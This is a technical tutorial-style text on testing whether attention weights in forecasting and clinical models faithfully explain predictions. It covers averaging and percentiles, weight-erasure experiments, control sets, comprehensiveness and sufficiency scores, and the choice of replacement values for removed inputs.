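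Adding up the weights of related variables makes the result more stable. In the thermometer example, the sum is 0.4 in every run. The analyst should choose the groups before seeing the weights. The analyst should also compare each sum with the total the group would have if all variables were weighted equally, since a group of ten would then have ten times the weight of a single variable.

Xu and colleagues also sum weights by group, because they worry that many collinear variables spread out the variable weights. However, they group variables by whether their values are known in advance, not by correlation. They also penalise the model during training for spreading weight over several groups, so a large total for one group may result from the penalty and is weaker evidence about the data.

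Calendar information and recent measurements can replace each other too. Hertel and colleagues trained two transformers on the electrical load of a German grid operator, with similar forecast errors of 263 and 266 megawatts. Based on SHAP values, the most important inputs were the hour and the day of the week for one model, and the past week's load for the other. Hertel and colleagues calculated the values differently for the two models, which may explain part of the difference, but they argue that a model can reasonably infer the usual daily pattern from either source.

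### Averages that hide different regimes

If a variable has a weight of 0.9 in half of the cases and 0.1 in the other half, its average is 0.5, which describes none of them. Percentiles reveal this. Lim and colleagues calculate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of every variable weight over the test set. For the past sales in the retail model, these are 0.304, 0.324 and 0.353, so the median describes most cases well. The future inputs of their model for stock-market volatility are far less consistent:

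| Future input | Median weight | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the month | 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.91 |
| Day of the week | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| Week of the year | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Month | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.71 |
| Days since the start of the data | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

In about a tenth of the cases the month has a weight above 0.7, even though its median weight is very small and the day of the month has the dominant median. The medians add up to only 0.84, while the weights in each forecast add up to 1, so the medians don't describe a typical forecast. Percentiles are also computed separately for each variable, so finding out when the month has most of the weight requires looking at the individual cases.

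Rare conditions are easy to miss even with percentiles. A holiday indicator with a weight of 0.6 on ten days a year and 0.01 on all others averages 0.026, and its 90th percentile is 0.01. Yet it may be the most important input on the days that are hardest to forecast. In the German load data, Hertel and colleagues found that holidays contributed little overall. In two December forecasts, however, the model seemed to treat low demand as normal for that month and raised its forecast on weekdays that were not holidays.

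**Distance from the average pattern.** To find unusual periods, Lim and colleagues compare the time weights of each forecast with the average pattern $\bar\alpha$. For two sets of weights $p$ and $q$, the distance is

$$\kappa(p,q) = \sqrt{1-\sum_j \sqrt{p_j q_j}}$$

The distance between a forecast's attention weights and the average pattern is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if no position has weight in both. A forecast is marked as belonging to an unusual period if its distance, averaged over all horizons, is above 0.3. With two positions and an average pattern of 0.5 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 have a distance of 0.23, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have a distance of 0.32, which is above the threshold.

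They applied this to the S&P 500 share index from 2001 to 2015. The distance peaked in periods of high volatility, including the 2008 financial crisis. The weights were spread evenly over the past year in calm periods and concentrated on sharp changes in trend in volatile ones. The overall average for the volatility data was flat, and from that alone the model would have seemed simply to smooth the past. This is a good argument for looking beyond the average, but it is based on one index over the training period, and a change in the weights doesn't establish that the forecasts depended on different inputs.

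The method works best when unusual periods are rare. If half the forecasts have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half have 0.1 and 0.9, the average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the method marks every forecast as unusual. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 instead, it marks none, even though the forecasts still have two clearly different patterns. Grouping similar sets of weights before averaging would find both patterns.

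If the analyst already suspects what separates the regimes, it is simpler to split the cases by that condition. Barić and colleagues generated data in which the value of one series determined which rule produced the next values of the others. They found that IMV-LSTM's average variable weights were wrong for two of the four series, and they suspect that the data were too complex for the model. Averaging the weights separately for each rule would have shown whether they changed with the rule. Xu and colleagues could make such a split with the labels they use to balance their training data. They label a window volatile if the target's highest and lowest values over the forecast period differ by more than a clinical threshold.

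### Importance learned during training

Instead of averaging attention weights, one can use the importance scores that IMV-LSTM learns during training. Guo and colleagues justify these scores by showing that histograms of the weights of three variables from a solar power plant, at two stages of training, did not clearly separate the variables by importance. Histograms of the time weights at different lags were no easier to interpret.

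Their method is expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for models with an unobserved quantity. Here the unobserved quantity is which variable's forecast "produced" the outcome. The variable weight $\beta_n$ serves as the probability of variable $n$ before the outcome is known. Training then alternates between these steps:

1. For each case $m$, update the probabilities using the true outcome $y_m$. A variable gains if its own forecast was close: $q_m^n \propto \beta_{m,n}\; p_n(y_m)$, where $p_n(y_m)$ is the probability density that variable $n$'s forecast gave to the outcome.
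2. Adjust the network's parameters to improve the variables' forecasts and bring the variable weights closer to $q$.
3. Set the importance of each variable to its average over the $M$ cases, $I_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m q_m^n$.

For example, suppose that past demand, temperature and wind speed give forecasts of 520, 560 and 500 megawatts, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 20, and the true demand turns out to be 560. The updated probabilities are 0.21, 0.78 and 0.003. Temperature goes from half the weight of past demand to nearly four times as much, because its forecast was right.

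Unlike the average attention weight, the importance is therefore higher for variables whose own forecasts were accurate, which is judged using outcomes that the model does not have when it makes a forecast. In the example, temperature's weight in the actual forecast was still 0.3. The measure is better suited to finding informative variables than to explaining what drove the model's past forecasts. It is also an average, so it can hide different regimes. The loss includes a term meant to keep individual cases close to the global pattern, and this term could suppress real differences between them.

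Guo and colleagues use the plain mean of the time weights, because applying the same procedure to time steps would require a more complicated model and more computation. Their maps of importance by lag therefore have all the weaknesses of an ordinary average.

To test the variable importances, they retrained the model on only the half of the variables ranked most important. The error of IMV-Tensor hardly changed on the pollution data (24.29 before, 24.12 after) or the solar data (156.32 before, 157.64 after), and fell from 0.009 to 0.007 for indoor temperature. When they chose the variables by their correlation with the target instead, the errors were higher, at 24.84, 161.98 and 0.013. The learned importances therefore selected a useful set of variables. This does not show that the original model relied on those variables as much as the importances indicate, since the retrained model can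 use them differently.

### Linking features across time steps

The scores so far give each input one number. Li and Padman want to trace how an early measurement affects the prediction through later ones, for example when declining kidney function leads to more hospital visits. Their main dataset covers 1,422 patients with chronic kidney disease, each with eight visits three months apart and 38 features per visit. The model predicts whether the disease will progress to kidney failure.

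Chain-of-Influence combines time weights and feature gates like RETAIN's with a transformer that attends between visits. For feature $i$ at visit $t$, it first calculates a local contribution from the time weight, the gates, the embedding matrix and the reading:

$$C_{t,i} = \alpha_t \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\, W_{k,i}\, x_{t,i}$$

It then averages the transformer's attention weights over all layers and heads to get one number $A_{t,t'}$ for each pair of visits. The influence of feature $i$ at visit $t$ on feature $j$ at a later visit $t'$ is the product

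$$\mathcal{I}(t,i;\,t',j) = C_{t,i}\; A_{t,t'}\; C_{t',j}$$

Li and Padman make the graph readable by keeping only the $k$ most influential features at the last visit, then the $k$ strongest predecessors of each at the visit before, and so on. In one patient's graph, a highlighted path runs from stage 5 kidney disease at one visit through the next two visits to the prediction.

The formula cannot show which feature influences which. Suppose the local contributions at one visit are 2 for diabetes and 1 for kidney function, those at the next visit are 3 for hospital claims and 1 for haemoglobin, and the attention between the visits is 0.5. Diabetes then has an influence of 3.0 on claims and 1.0 on haemoglobin, while kidney function has 1.5 and 0.5. Diabetes is twice as influential as kidney function for both targets, and would be for any other feature at the next visit, because the attention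 weight is the same for every pair of features across the two visits. All nodes at the same visit therefore have the same strongest predecessors in the graph.

The local contributions are also less exact than RETAIN's. They leave out the output weights, so they sum the embedding's coordinates as if each affected the prediction equally. The formula applies the time weights to each visit's original data, but the model applies them after the transformer has mixed the visits.

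Li and Padman's tests support the simpler scores. Hiding the visit with the largest time weight changed the kidney model's log-odds output by an average of 0.42, compared with 0.17 for a visit with a middling weight and 0.08 for one with a low weight. Hiding the feature with the highest total contribution changed it by 0.51, compared with 0.21 for a feature with a middling total and 0.11 for one with a low total. The feature totals keep their signs, so a feature that strongly lowers the predicted risk could end up in the low group. Absolute values might have separated the groups better. Neither test involves the links between features. Testing a link would require changing the earlier feature and checking whether the later one's effect on the prediction changes. Li and Padman describe the chains as statistical associations, not causal pathways, and warn that averaging the attention weights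 may obscure what individual components do.

### What to report with an average

An average weight should be reported with a measure of spread, the number of cases and the exact rule used to compute it. Spread over cases differs from spread over training runs. The percentiles that Lim and colleagues report cover only spread over cases, so even a narrow range may shift after retraining. Xu and colleagues report the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) from cross-validation, with a median of 0.307 across features. At that median, a feature with a mean weight of 0.05 has a standard deviation of about 0.015, which is too large to rank it confidently below a feature with a mean weight of 0.06.

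The number of cases can overstate the amount of evidence when windows overlap. A year of hourly forecasts gives 8,760 cases, but with a 24-hour window, neighbouring cases share 23 of their 24 hours. The number of separate days, patients or sites is a better measure, and resampling whole days or patients gives a more realistic estimate of uncertainty than resampling single forecasts.

The rule should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the calculation. For the electricity example, a complete entry might be: "For each forecast, we multiplied the time weight by the variable weight for temperature at each lag from 1 to 24, then summed the products. Across 8,760 hourly forecasts from 365 days at one site, the median was 0.31 and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.05 and 0.62. An even share would be 0.20. Medians from five training runs ranged from 0.22 to 0.37."

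## Testing by changing the attention weights

A direct way to test an attention weight is to alter it in the trained model and see how much the output changes. The shuffling and adversarial tests of the 2019 dispute change all of an input's weights at once. Weight erasure sets only a few weights to zero, so it can show whether the items highlighted in a heat map affect the output more than the others do.

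### How weight erasure works

1. Run the trained model on one input and record its output and attention weights.
2. Choose the items to erase, such as the three with the largest weights.
3. Set their weights to zero.
4. Divide the remaining weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Rerun only the part of the model that follows the attention layer, leaving the value vectors as they were.
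6. Measure how far the output has moved.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with a control set of items and compare the results.

Without step 4, the context vector would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. With a linear output layer, where $s_j$ is what the layer computes from item $j$'s value vector, erasing a set $S$ changes the forecast from $z$ to

$$z_{-S} = \frac{z - \sum_{j \in S} a_j s_j}{1 - \sum_{j \in S} a_j}$$

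Suppose an electricity model gives six variables the following weights, for a forecast of 509.8 megawatts:

| Variable | Weight | $s_j$ (MW) | Change in forecast after erasure (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past demand | 0.40 | 540 | −20.1 |
| Temperature | 0.20 | 520 | −2.6 |
| Wind speed | 0.15 | 480 | +5.3 |
| Price | 0.12 | 440 | +9.5 |
| Cloud cover | 0.08 | 500 | +0.9 |
| Humidity | 0.05 | 500 | +0.5 |

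Temperature has the second-largest weight, but erasing it has only the fourth-largest effect on the forecast. The weights look very reliable if we compare only the largest with the smallest, because erasing past demand moves the forecast forty times as far as erasing humidity.

### Removing one weight from a text classifier

Serrano and Smith (2019) introduced the procedure in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, working independently of Jain and Wallace. They deliberately made the test easy to pass by asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, not the original words. They compared the model's outputs with each other rather than with the true labels, since a wrong prediction can still have a faithful explanation.

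They trained classifiers to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp, which have five or ten possible values. Some models combined words into sentences and then applied attention to the sentences. Others applied a single attention layer to all the words. Each design had one version with a recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder that mixes only neighbouring items, and one with no encoder. They tested only the last attention layer.

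For each text, Serrano and Smith erased the largest weight, then separately a randomly chosen other weight, and recorded whether the predicted class changed. The table gives the results for the recurrent models with attention over sentences, as percentages of the test texts:

| Dataset | Sentences per text | Only the top weight changes the class | Only the random weight does | Both do | Neither does |
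|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDb | 16.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Erasing the top attention weight changed the predicted class more often than erasing a random one. In texts where only one of the two erasures changed the class, it was the top weight's erasure nearly three times as often on Amazon and almost nine times as often on IMDb. Yet erasing the top weight left the class unchanged in 86 to 91% of texts, even though most of these texts have only a handful of sentences.

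The predicted class can stay the same while its probability drops, so Serrano and Smith also measured the divergence between the predicted probabilities before and after each erasure. Erasing the top weight nearly always had a larger effect than erasing a random one, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were nearly equal. But even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. A large difference between two cells of a heat map is therefore weak evidence of a large difference in their effects.

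### Removing weights until the prediction changes

If several sentences support the same class, erasing any one of them may do little, because the others still support it. Serrano and Smith therefore erased items one after another until the predicted class changed. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. With a good ranking, the predicted class should change after only a few erasures.

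Ordering by attention often needed fewer erasures than a random order, but ordering by gradient did better. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

A model with a linear output layer shows why. The gradient of its class score with respect to $a_j$ is $s_j$, so ranking by gradient removes first the items that most support the predicted class per unit of weight. Ranking by attention also removes heavily weighted items that lower the class score, which strengthens the prediction and delays the change.

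Ranking by gradient alone ignores the size of the attention weights, so the top-ranked item may have almost no weight to remove. The results of erasing a single weight fit this explanation. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the weight ranked first by gradient changed the predicted class less often than erasing the largest weight. Erasing the weight ranked first by the product of gradient and weight changed the class more often than erasing the largest weight in all 24 models.

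The comparison somewhat favours the gradient ranking, which uses the predicted class, while the attention ranking does not. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that large attention weights might mark items that push towards any class. But a reader who takes a heat map as the reason for a particular prediction needs a ranking of the items behind that prediction, which attention failed to provide.

Under every ranking, surprisingly many items had to be erased before the predicted class changed, especially in recurrent models with attention over hundreds of words. For some combinations of model, dataset and ranking, at least half of the texts kept their class until nearly every item was gone. Serrano and Smith left out texts whose class never changed, so these results understate how many erasures the predictions could withstand. The results agree with Tutek and Šnajder's later finding that most hidden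 states of such a recurrent model lead to nearly the same prediction on their own.

Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the test on an LSTM trained to keep its hidden states different from one another, and found that its predictions changed much earlier. In question answering, even their ordinary LSTM changed its answer quickly, because it attended to the answer words themselves. When the task was to recognise paraphrases, predictions changed late, which they attribute to the need to read the whole sentence. A late change can therefore mean either that the weights are uninformative or that the prediction depends on many items.

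Because a forecast has no class to change, one could instead count how many attention weights must be erased to move it by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, such as the model's usual error. But the size of the movement is more informative than this count.

### The erasure test of CVTA

In October 2026, *CVTA* brought weight erasure to clinical forecasting. For each variable, the model keeps the latest value, the slope between the last two values and the time since the last measurement. One attention branch weights the variables' latest values and another weights their slopes. Each branch produces a correction, and the model adds both to the target's own latest value:

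$$\hat y = x + \hat y_{\text{value}} + \hat y_{\text{slope}}$$

CVTA's designers tested the weights on the PhysioNet data, which cover 8,000 intensive-care stays and 37 variables, and held out a fifth of the stays. They erased the three largest weights in each branch, renormalised the rest and compared the squared errors before and after. Erasing the largest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95% interval 0.0415 to 0.0420). Erasing the three smallest lowered it by 0.000011. The designers conclude that the weights "are indeed faithful".

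The second result was almost guaranteed. In one of the paper's examples, a forecast of creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), the three largest weights add up to 0.91. The eight largest add up to 0.967, so the other 29 variables share about 0.033, and the three smallest can hold at most 0.0034 together. Redistributing so little weight could hardly matter unless the value vectors of those three variables were enormous. The test therefore mostly compares moving nearly all the weight with moving almost none.

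Moving nearly all the weight creates a different problem, because the attention layer then produces a mixture that probably never occurred in training for this target. In the creatinine example, renormalising multiplies every remaining weight by 11, so the weight on blood urea nitrogen goes from 0.015 to 0.16.

The size of the error suggests that this happened often. CVTA's normal error on these data is 0.00226, and repeating each variable's latest value gives an error of 0.00273. If erasure only removed useful information, the error should have been near 0.00273. Instead it rose to about 0.044, sixteen times as high, so the model must have added badly wrong corrections to the latest values. Layer normalisation probably contributes, because it rescales the altered vector to a standard size before the model computes the correction.

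Retraining suggests that the weights matter much less. CVTA's designers trained a version in which each variable could attend only to itself, and its error was 0.00238. The links between variables, which are the interesting part of the heat map, reduce the error by only about 5%. As with the text classifiers, the trained network depends on its learned weights far more than the task requires.

Squared error is also the wrong outcome for a test of faithfulness. If a model forecasts 520 megawatts, the true value is 530 and erasure raises the forecast to 540, the error has not changed although the forecast has moved by 20. In general, a change of $\Delta$ in a forecast whose original error was $e$ (true value minus forecast) changes the squared error by

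$$\Delta^2 - 2\Delta e$$

For the top three weights, this makes little difference. The error grew so much that the root-mean-square change in the forecasts must have been at least 0.16, more than three times the model's usual error of about 0.05. The near-zero average change in error for the bottom three is less informative, because rises and falls can cancel. For albumin, the squared error rose from 0.01967 to 0.01993, a change 23 times as large as the overall average and in the opposite direction.

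The narrow interval is misleading too. CVTA's designers resampled individual predictions, but predictions for the same patient resemble one another. The dataset's statistics imply roughly 430 recorded values per stay. If the changes in error within a stay had a correlation $\rho$ of only 0.05, an interval that allowed for $m = 430$ related predictions would be wider by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho} \approx 4.7$$

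The interval would then run from about 0.0405 to 0.0429. That is still far from zero, so the direction of the result is reliable, though its precision is not. The interval also doesn't account for differences between training runs.

Finally, the weights leave out the target's latest value, which enters the forecast without passing through attention. In the creatinine example, the latest value is 8.89 milligrams per decilitre and the forecast is 9.34. The two attention branches supply only the difference of 0.45. Creatinine's own weight of 0.84 applies only to this difference, so erasing it leaves the 8.89 in place.

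CVTA computes the keys from the time since each measurement and from whether a variable has been measured at all, not from the measured values. Two patients with the same measurement times therefore get the same weights, however different their results are. This means a heat map for one patient cannot show that a lactate measurement received more weight because its value was alarming.

The test shows that the trained model depends heavily on its largest weights. It rules out the worst case from the text classifiers, in which one could move most of the weight without changing the prediction. It does not show that the weights correctly rank the variables with middling weights, or that erasing other variables with the same total weight would have done less damage.

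The averages also hide large differences between targets. Erasing the top three weights multiplied the error by 131 for oxygen saturation, but by only 1.4 for ALT, a liver enzyme, and 1.2 for troponin I, a marker of heart damage. The evidence for the heat map is therefore much stronger for some targets than for others.

### Controls that separate the items from the amount of weight

A random control is the least one should add. *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026) includes one in a test of an influenza model that reads 36 weeks of case statistics and written summaries. The model has two attention pathways between the numbers and the text. The test masks three weeks at a time in each, and the table gives the rise in mean squared error:

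| Pathway | Three most attended weeks | Three random weeks | Three least attended weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to numerical | 1.444 | 0.167 | 0.003 |
| Numerical to text | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

The most attended weeks stand out in the first pathway. In the second, masking random weeks did more than half as much damage as masking the most attended ones, so the ranking there is not very informative. Comparing only the top and bottom weeks would have shown just that masking the top weeks did twice the damage. The paper describes masking the weeks' "information", so the test may remove more than their attention weights.

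According to the paper, the most attended weeks in the first pathway were overwhelmingly the most recent ones, which help most forecasting models anyway. A useful control would be to mask the three newest weeks in every case, regardless of their weights. If that hurt the forecasts as much as masking the most attended weeks, the attention map would add nothing to the rule that recent weeks matter.

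Random sets of the same size still hold much less weight than the top set. Controls of equal mass correct for this by matching the top set's total weight. In the electricity example, past demand has a weight of 0.40, and so do temperature, price and cloud cover together. Erasing past demand moves the forecast by 20.1 megawatts, while erasing the other three moves it by 11.9. Erasing a second set of equal mass (temperature, wind speed and humidity) moves it by 4.9. The amount of weight moved therefore doesn't fully explain the effect of erasing past demand. If all three results had been about 20, the test would have shown only that moving 40% of the weight changes the forecast.

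A single control set may be unrepresentative by chance, so it is better to draw many. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) does this, although it switches off whole attention heads rather than single weights. The study ranked the 144 heads of the language model GPT-2 small on one part of the data and tested the top five on another. It compared the effect of switching off these five with the effect of switching off 1,000 random sets of heads and 1,000 sets matched by layer. The top five had a larger effect than both kinds of control set, with $p = 0.001$, about the lowest value that 1,000 draws can give.

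It was much less clear that these heads were specific to the task of copying earlier text. The study compared their effect on copying with their effect on unrelated arithmetic. Their extra effect on copying barely exceeded that of random heads ($p = 0.078$), and the result was weaker still in a repeat with 500 examples ($p = 0.274$). The same check can be applied to a forecasting model. If erasing a time step disturbs all of the model's outputs equally, the step's weight doesn't explain one output in particular.

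When the top items hold more than half of the weight, as in the creatinine forecast, the remaining items cannot form a control set of equal total weight. One can instead take a small fixed amount of weight, such as 0.05, from the top set and spread it over the remaining items, then do the same with a control set.

### Doses and full rankings

Small changes also keep the model closer to states that it met in training. A dose-response curve shows whether the conclusion depends on an extreme intervention. Reducing weight $a_j$ by a fraction $d$ and renormalising changes a linear forecast by

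$$-\frac{d\,a_j}{1 - d\,a_j}\,(s_j - z)$$

Reducing the attention weight on past demand by 25, 50, 75 and 100% lowers the forecast by 3.4, 7.6, 12.9 and 20.1 megawatts. Each further reduction has a larger effect even in this simple model, so some steepening is normal. If the effect stayed near zero up to 75% and then jumped, that would suggest that full erasure had given the later layers inputs unlike those they saw in training.

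The dose can also be the number of items. The influenza test varied this from 1 to 12 weeks. The top, random and bottom selections ranked in the same order throughout, and the gaps between them widened as the number of weeks increased. This is better evidence than a result for three weeks alone, though it doesn't remove the problem with recent weeks.

To test the whole heat map, one can erase each variable in turn and correlate the weights with the absolute changes in the forecast. In the electricity example, the rank correlation is 0.77 rather than 1 because temperature and price swap places. Part of any such agreement is arithmetic, since almost any vector contributes little when multiplied by a tiny weight. To measure how much agreement arithmetic alone produces, one can repeatedly shuffle the weights among the variables and redo the erasures. Only agreement beyond that level suggests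 that training put the weight where it makes a difference.

The noisy order of small weights also distorts Kendall's $\tau$, as it did in Jain and Wallace's comparison. In the creatinine example, the 29 variables with the smallest weights form 406 of the 666 possible pairs, so $\tau$ would mainly reflect the order of weights that hardly matter. It also helps to report how many of the five largest weights belong to the five variables with the largest effects.

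### Counting patients or series instead of predictions

As with average weights, it is better to resample whole patients or series than single predictions. The right unit is the one the conclusion is about, such as the patient for a claim about new patients or the shop for a claim about new shops.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tests an attribution method by removing inputs in order of importance. For each sales series, it calculates the gap between the results of removing inputs in the attribution's order and in a random order, then tests the average gap over 30 series. For one of its two measures, the standard deviation across series was about as large as the mean, which gives a $t$ value of around 5.5. This is strong evidence that the method works on average, but not that it works for any particular series. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, about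 one series in six would have a gap in the wrong direction.

The same principle applies when one only describes the weights. Jeong and colleagues plotted their reactor model's attention for the accident scenario it predicted best, then checked each general claim against 42 scenarios. The model tended to attend to recent steps in all 42.

### A weighted state is not a raw input

Weight erasure takes place after the encoder has run. If an LSTM has carried the temperature at lag 5 into later hidden states, erasing the weight at lag 5 doesn't remove the temperature information from those states. A small effect then shows only that the prediction depended little on the hidden state at lag 5, though it may still have depended on the temperature at that lag.

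Serrano and Smith's results depended heavily on the encoder. Changing a prediction required erasing far fewer attention weights with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, especially in the models with attention over words. Without an encoder, the number of erasures needed fell sharply again, and attention ranked the items by importance about as well as gradients did, or better. The recurrent network had evidently spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states.

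Erasure also keeps the other weights in their original proportions, so it misses any effect a raw input has by changing the weights. Altering the input and rerunning the whole model would include that effect.

CVTA is a partial exception, because each of its value vectors comes from one variable and the model has only one attention layer per branch. Erasing urine output in both branches removes that variable completely from the creatinine forecast. The published test, however, erased the top three variables in each branch, so a variable erased in one branch may remain in the other. The model also adds the latest creatinine value directly, so no change to the weights can remove it, and testing its role requires changing the input.

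## Testing by removing or altering inputs

Testing whether a reading influenced the output requires changing the reading and rerunning the whole model, because editing an attention weight leaves the raw readings in place. Most forecasting models need a value in every cell, so removing a reading usually means replacing it, and the choice of replacement can determine the test's result.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

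DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two scores that many later studies use. Let $R$ be the set of top-ranked inputs and $f$ the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

Here $x \setminus R$ is the input without the top-ranked items, and $f(R)$ is the probability when the model sees only those items. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is confusing, since a low score means that the items suffice.)

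Suppose an intensive-care model predicts death with a probability of 0.80. The probability falls to 0.55 when the top tenth of the readings is removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.25. It is 0.72 when only those readings are kept, so sufficiency is 0.08. DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of items and average the results. Comprehensiveness values of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.50 would average 0.26.

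Whether 0.26 is good depends on the model. Removing the same numbers of readings at random might lower the output of a sensitive model by 0.20 and that of a robust one by 0.01, so every model needs its own random baseline, and scores from different models are hard to compare. For a forecast in megawatts, one can use the absolute change, because neither a rise nor a fall in the value counts as support for the forecast.

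Attention did poorly in the original benchmark. On film reviews, its average comprehensiveness was 0.129, compared with 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random scores. On a fact-checking dataset it was 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random scores. Yet on five of the seven datasets, attention matched the passages people had marked as evidence better than gradients or LIME did. DeYoung and colleagues took this as a sign that attention may be plausible without being faithful.

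The two scores can also contradict each other. Take a model with three inputs. It gives a probability of 0.2 when all are missing, adds 0.5 if A or B is present (both together add no more than one), and adds 0.2 if C is present:

| Highlighted input | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

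C is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, but A is better by sufficiency. This conflict matters in practice because neighbouring readings in a time series often duplicate each other, as A and B do here. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the squared difference between the predicted change, based on the scores, and the observed change, averaged over many random alterations. It therefore tests the sizes of the scores, but attention weights are not in the output's units.

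Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to ambiguity in the explanation itself. Highlighted inputs can mean that the prediction depended on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. A heat map doesn't show which is meant. Saying that a reading drove the forecast has the same ambiguity, so it is safer to report both measures.

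### What replaces a removed reading

Suppose an electricity model adds 4 megawatts for every degree of the average temperature over the past six hours. The readings, from oldest to newest, were 28, 29, 30, 30, 31 and 32 degrees, after 27 degrees in the hour before. The table shows how far the forecast moves, in megawatts, under four replacement rules:

| Replacement | Only the reading at lag 5 | All six readings |
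|---|---|---|
| Zero degrees | −19.3 | −120 |
| Long-run mean (15 degrees) | −9.3 | −60 |
| Last value before the gap | −0.7 | −12 |
| Value generated from the remaining data | 0.0 | −24 |

For the last row, a second model estimates a single missing reading as 29 degrees, using the two neighbouring readings. When all six readings are missing, it can use only the date and older readings, and it estimates an average of 24 degrees.

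All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. Replacing the reading with the mean shows how the forecast differs from one for average weather. Using the last value shows the effect of the change since the gap began. Using a generated value shows what the reading added beyond what the rest of the data implied, and a single hour's reading added nothing. Using zero degrees shows the effect of a sudden frost in a heatwave, which is rarely of interest.

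Standardising the data doesn't remove the need to choose a replacement value, because it only makes zero the series' mean. Hertel and colleagues point out that replacing a holiday indicator with "no holiday" gives every ordinary day an importance of zero by construction. The hour of the day has no neutral value, since setting it to midnight for a whole week, for example, creates an input that cannot occur.

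US lending rules contain the same choice of baseline. A lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official commentary allows the lender to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those at or just above the passing score. The two comparisons may give different reasons for the same decision.

Extreme replacements can hide real differences between rankings. The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues compared several rules for hiding image patches. When the researchers replaced patches with a fixed value far below any in the test images, a random removal order scored 0.355 (lower is better), and the six explanation methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. The damage to the image had apparently ruined the predictions regardless of the order. The methods differed much more clearly from a random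 order when the researchers hid patches inside the transformer's attention computation, which is the rule they used for the scores given earlier. The two leading methods, Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout, also swapped ranks under some of the rules.

Classification of time series has a further trap. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions* (2025) uses a degradation score, which removes time steps from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order:

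$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{least first}} - p_i^{\text{most first}}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the predicted class after $i$ removals, and the replacement is zero or random noise. A positive score means that removing the most relevant steps first lowers this probability more. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) addresses the problem that such removals can affect classes differently. This could happen, for example, when classifying engines by their vibrations. If healthy engines produce an almost flat signal, replacing readings with zeros makes any engine look healthy. The probability of "faulty" then falls quickly while that of "healthy" never does, so the same explanation method looks excellent for faulty engines and useless for healthy ones. Reporting the score separately for each class, and repeating the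 test with noise, would reveal this.

### Blocks, correlated groups and impossible inputs

In the temperature example, replacing the single reading moves the forecast by at most 19.3 megawatts, because the neighbouring readings keep the average up, while replacing all six moves it by up to 120. Single-point removal therefore understates the importance of smooth variables relative to spiky ones. The replaced block should be about as long as the pattern the model is suspected of using, such as a night's cold or a day's demand.

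Grouping inputs into blocks also takes less computation. Hertel and colleagues explain forecasts that use a week of hourly data and cover the next week, with 2,184 input values. Estimating a SHAP value for each input value separately, with ten random orders run in both directions and 100 samples for each absent value, takes 4,368,000 model runs per forecast. They reduced this to 26,000 by treating each past day of load as one group and each other variable's whole series as another.

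Their replacements preserve the structure within each group. For a missing day, they insert 24 consecutive load values from the training data, so the curve is smooth within the day, although it may jump at midnight. They shift the hour of the day by a constant instead of drawing each hour independently. Independent draws could put Friday noon directly after Monday midnight, and they also produce temperatures of 30 degrees in winter. Such inputs fail the validity condition for a test of faithfulness.

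Correlated variables, such as dew point and humidity, should also be removed as a group, because the model can use one in place of the other. The result then applies to the whole group, and dividing it among the variables requires another assumption.

Hiding parts of the input during training, as Madsen and colleagues do, avoids the need for replacements. Hertel and colleagues applied this idea to forecasting with SHAPformer, one of the two transformers they trained on the German load data. Each past day and each other variable had a 50% chance of being hidden in every training example. The model hides a day by masking that day's time steps in the attention layers.

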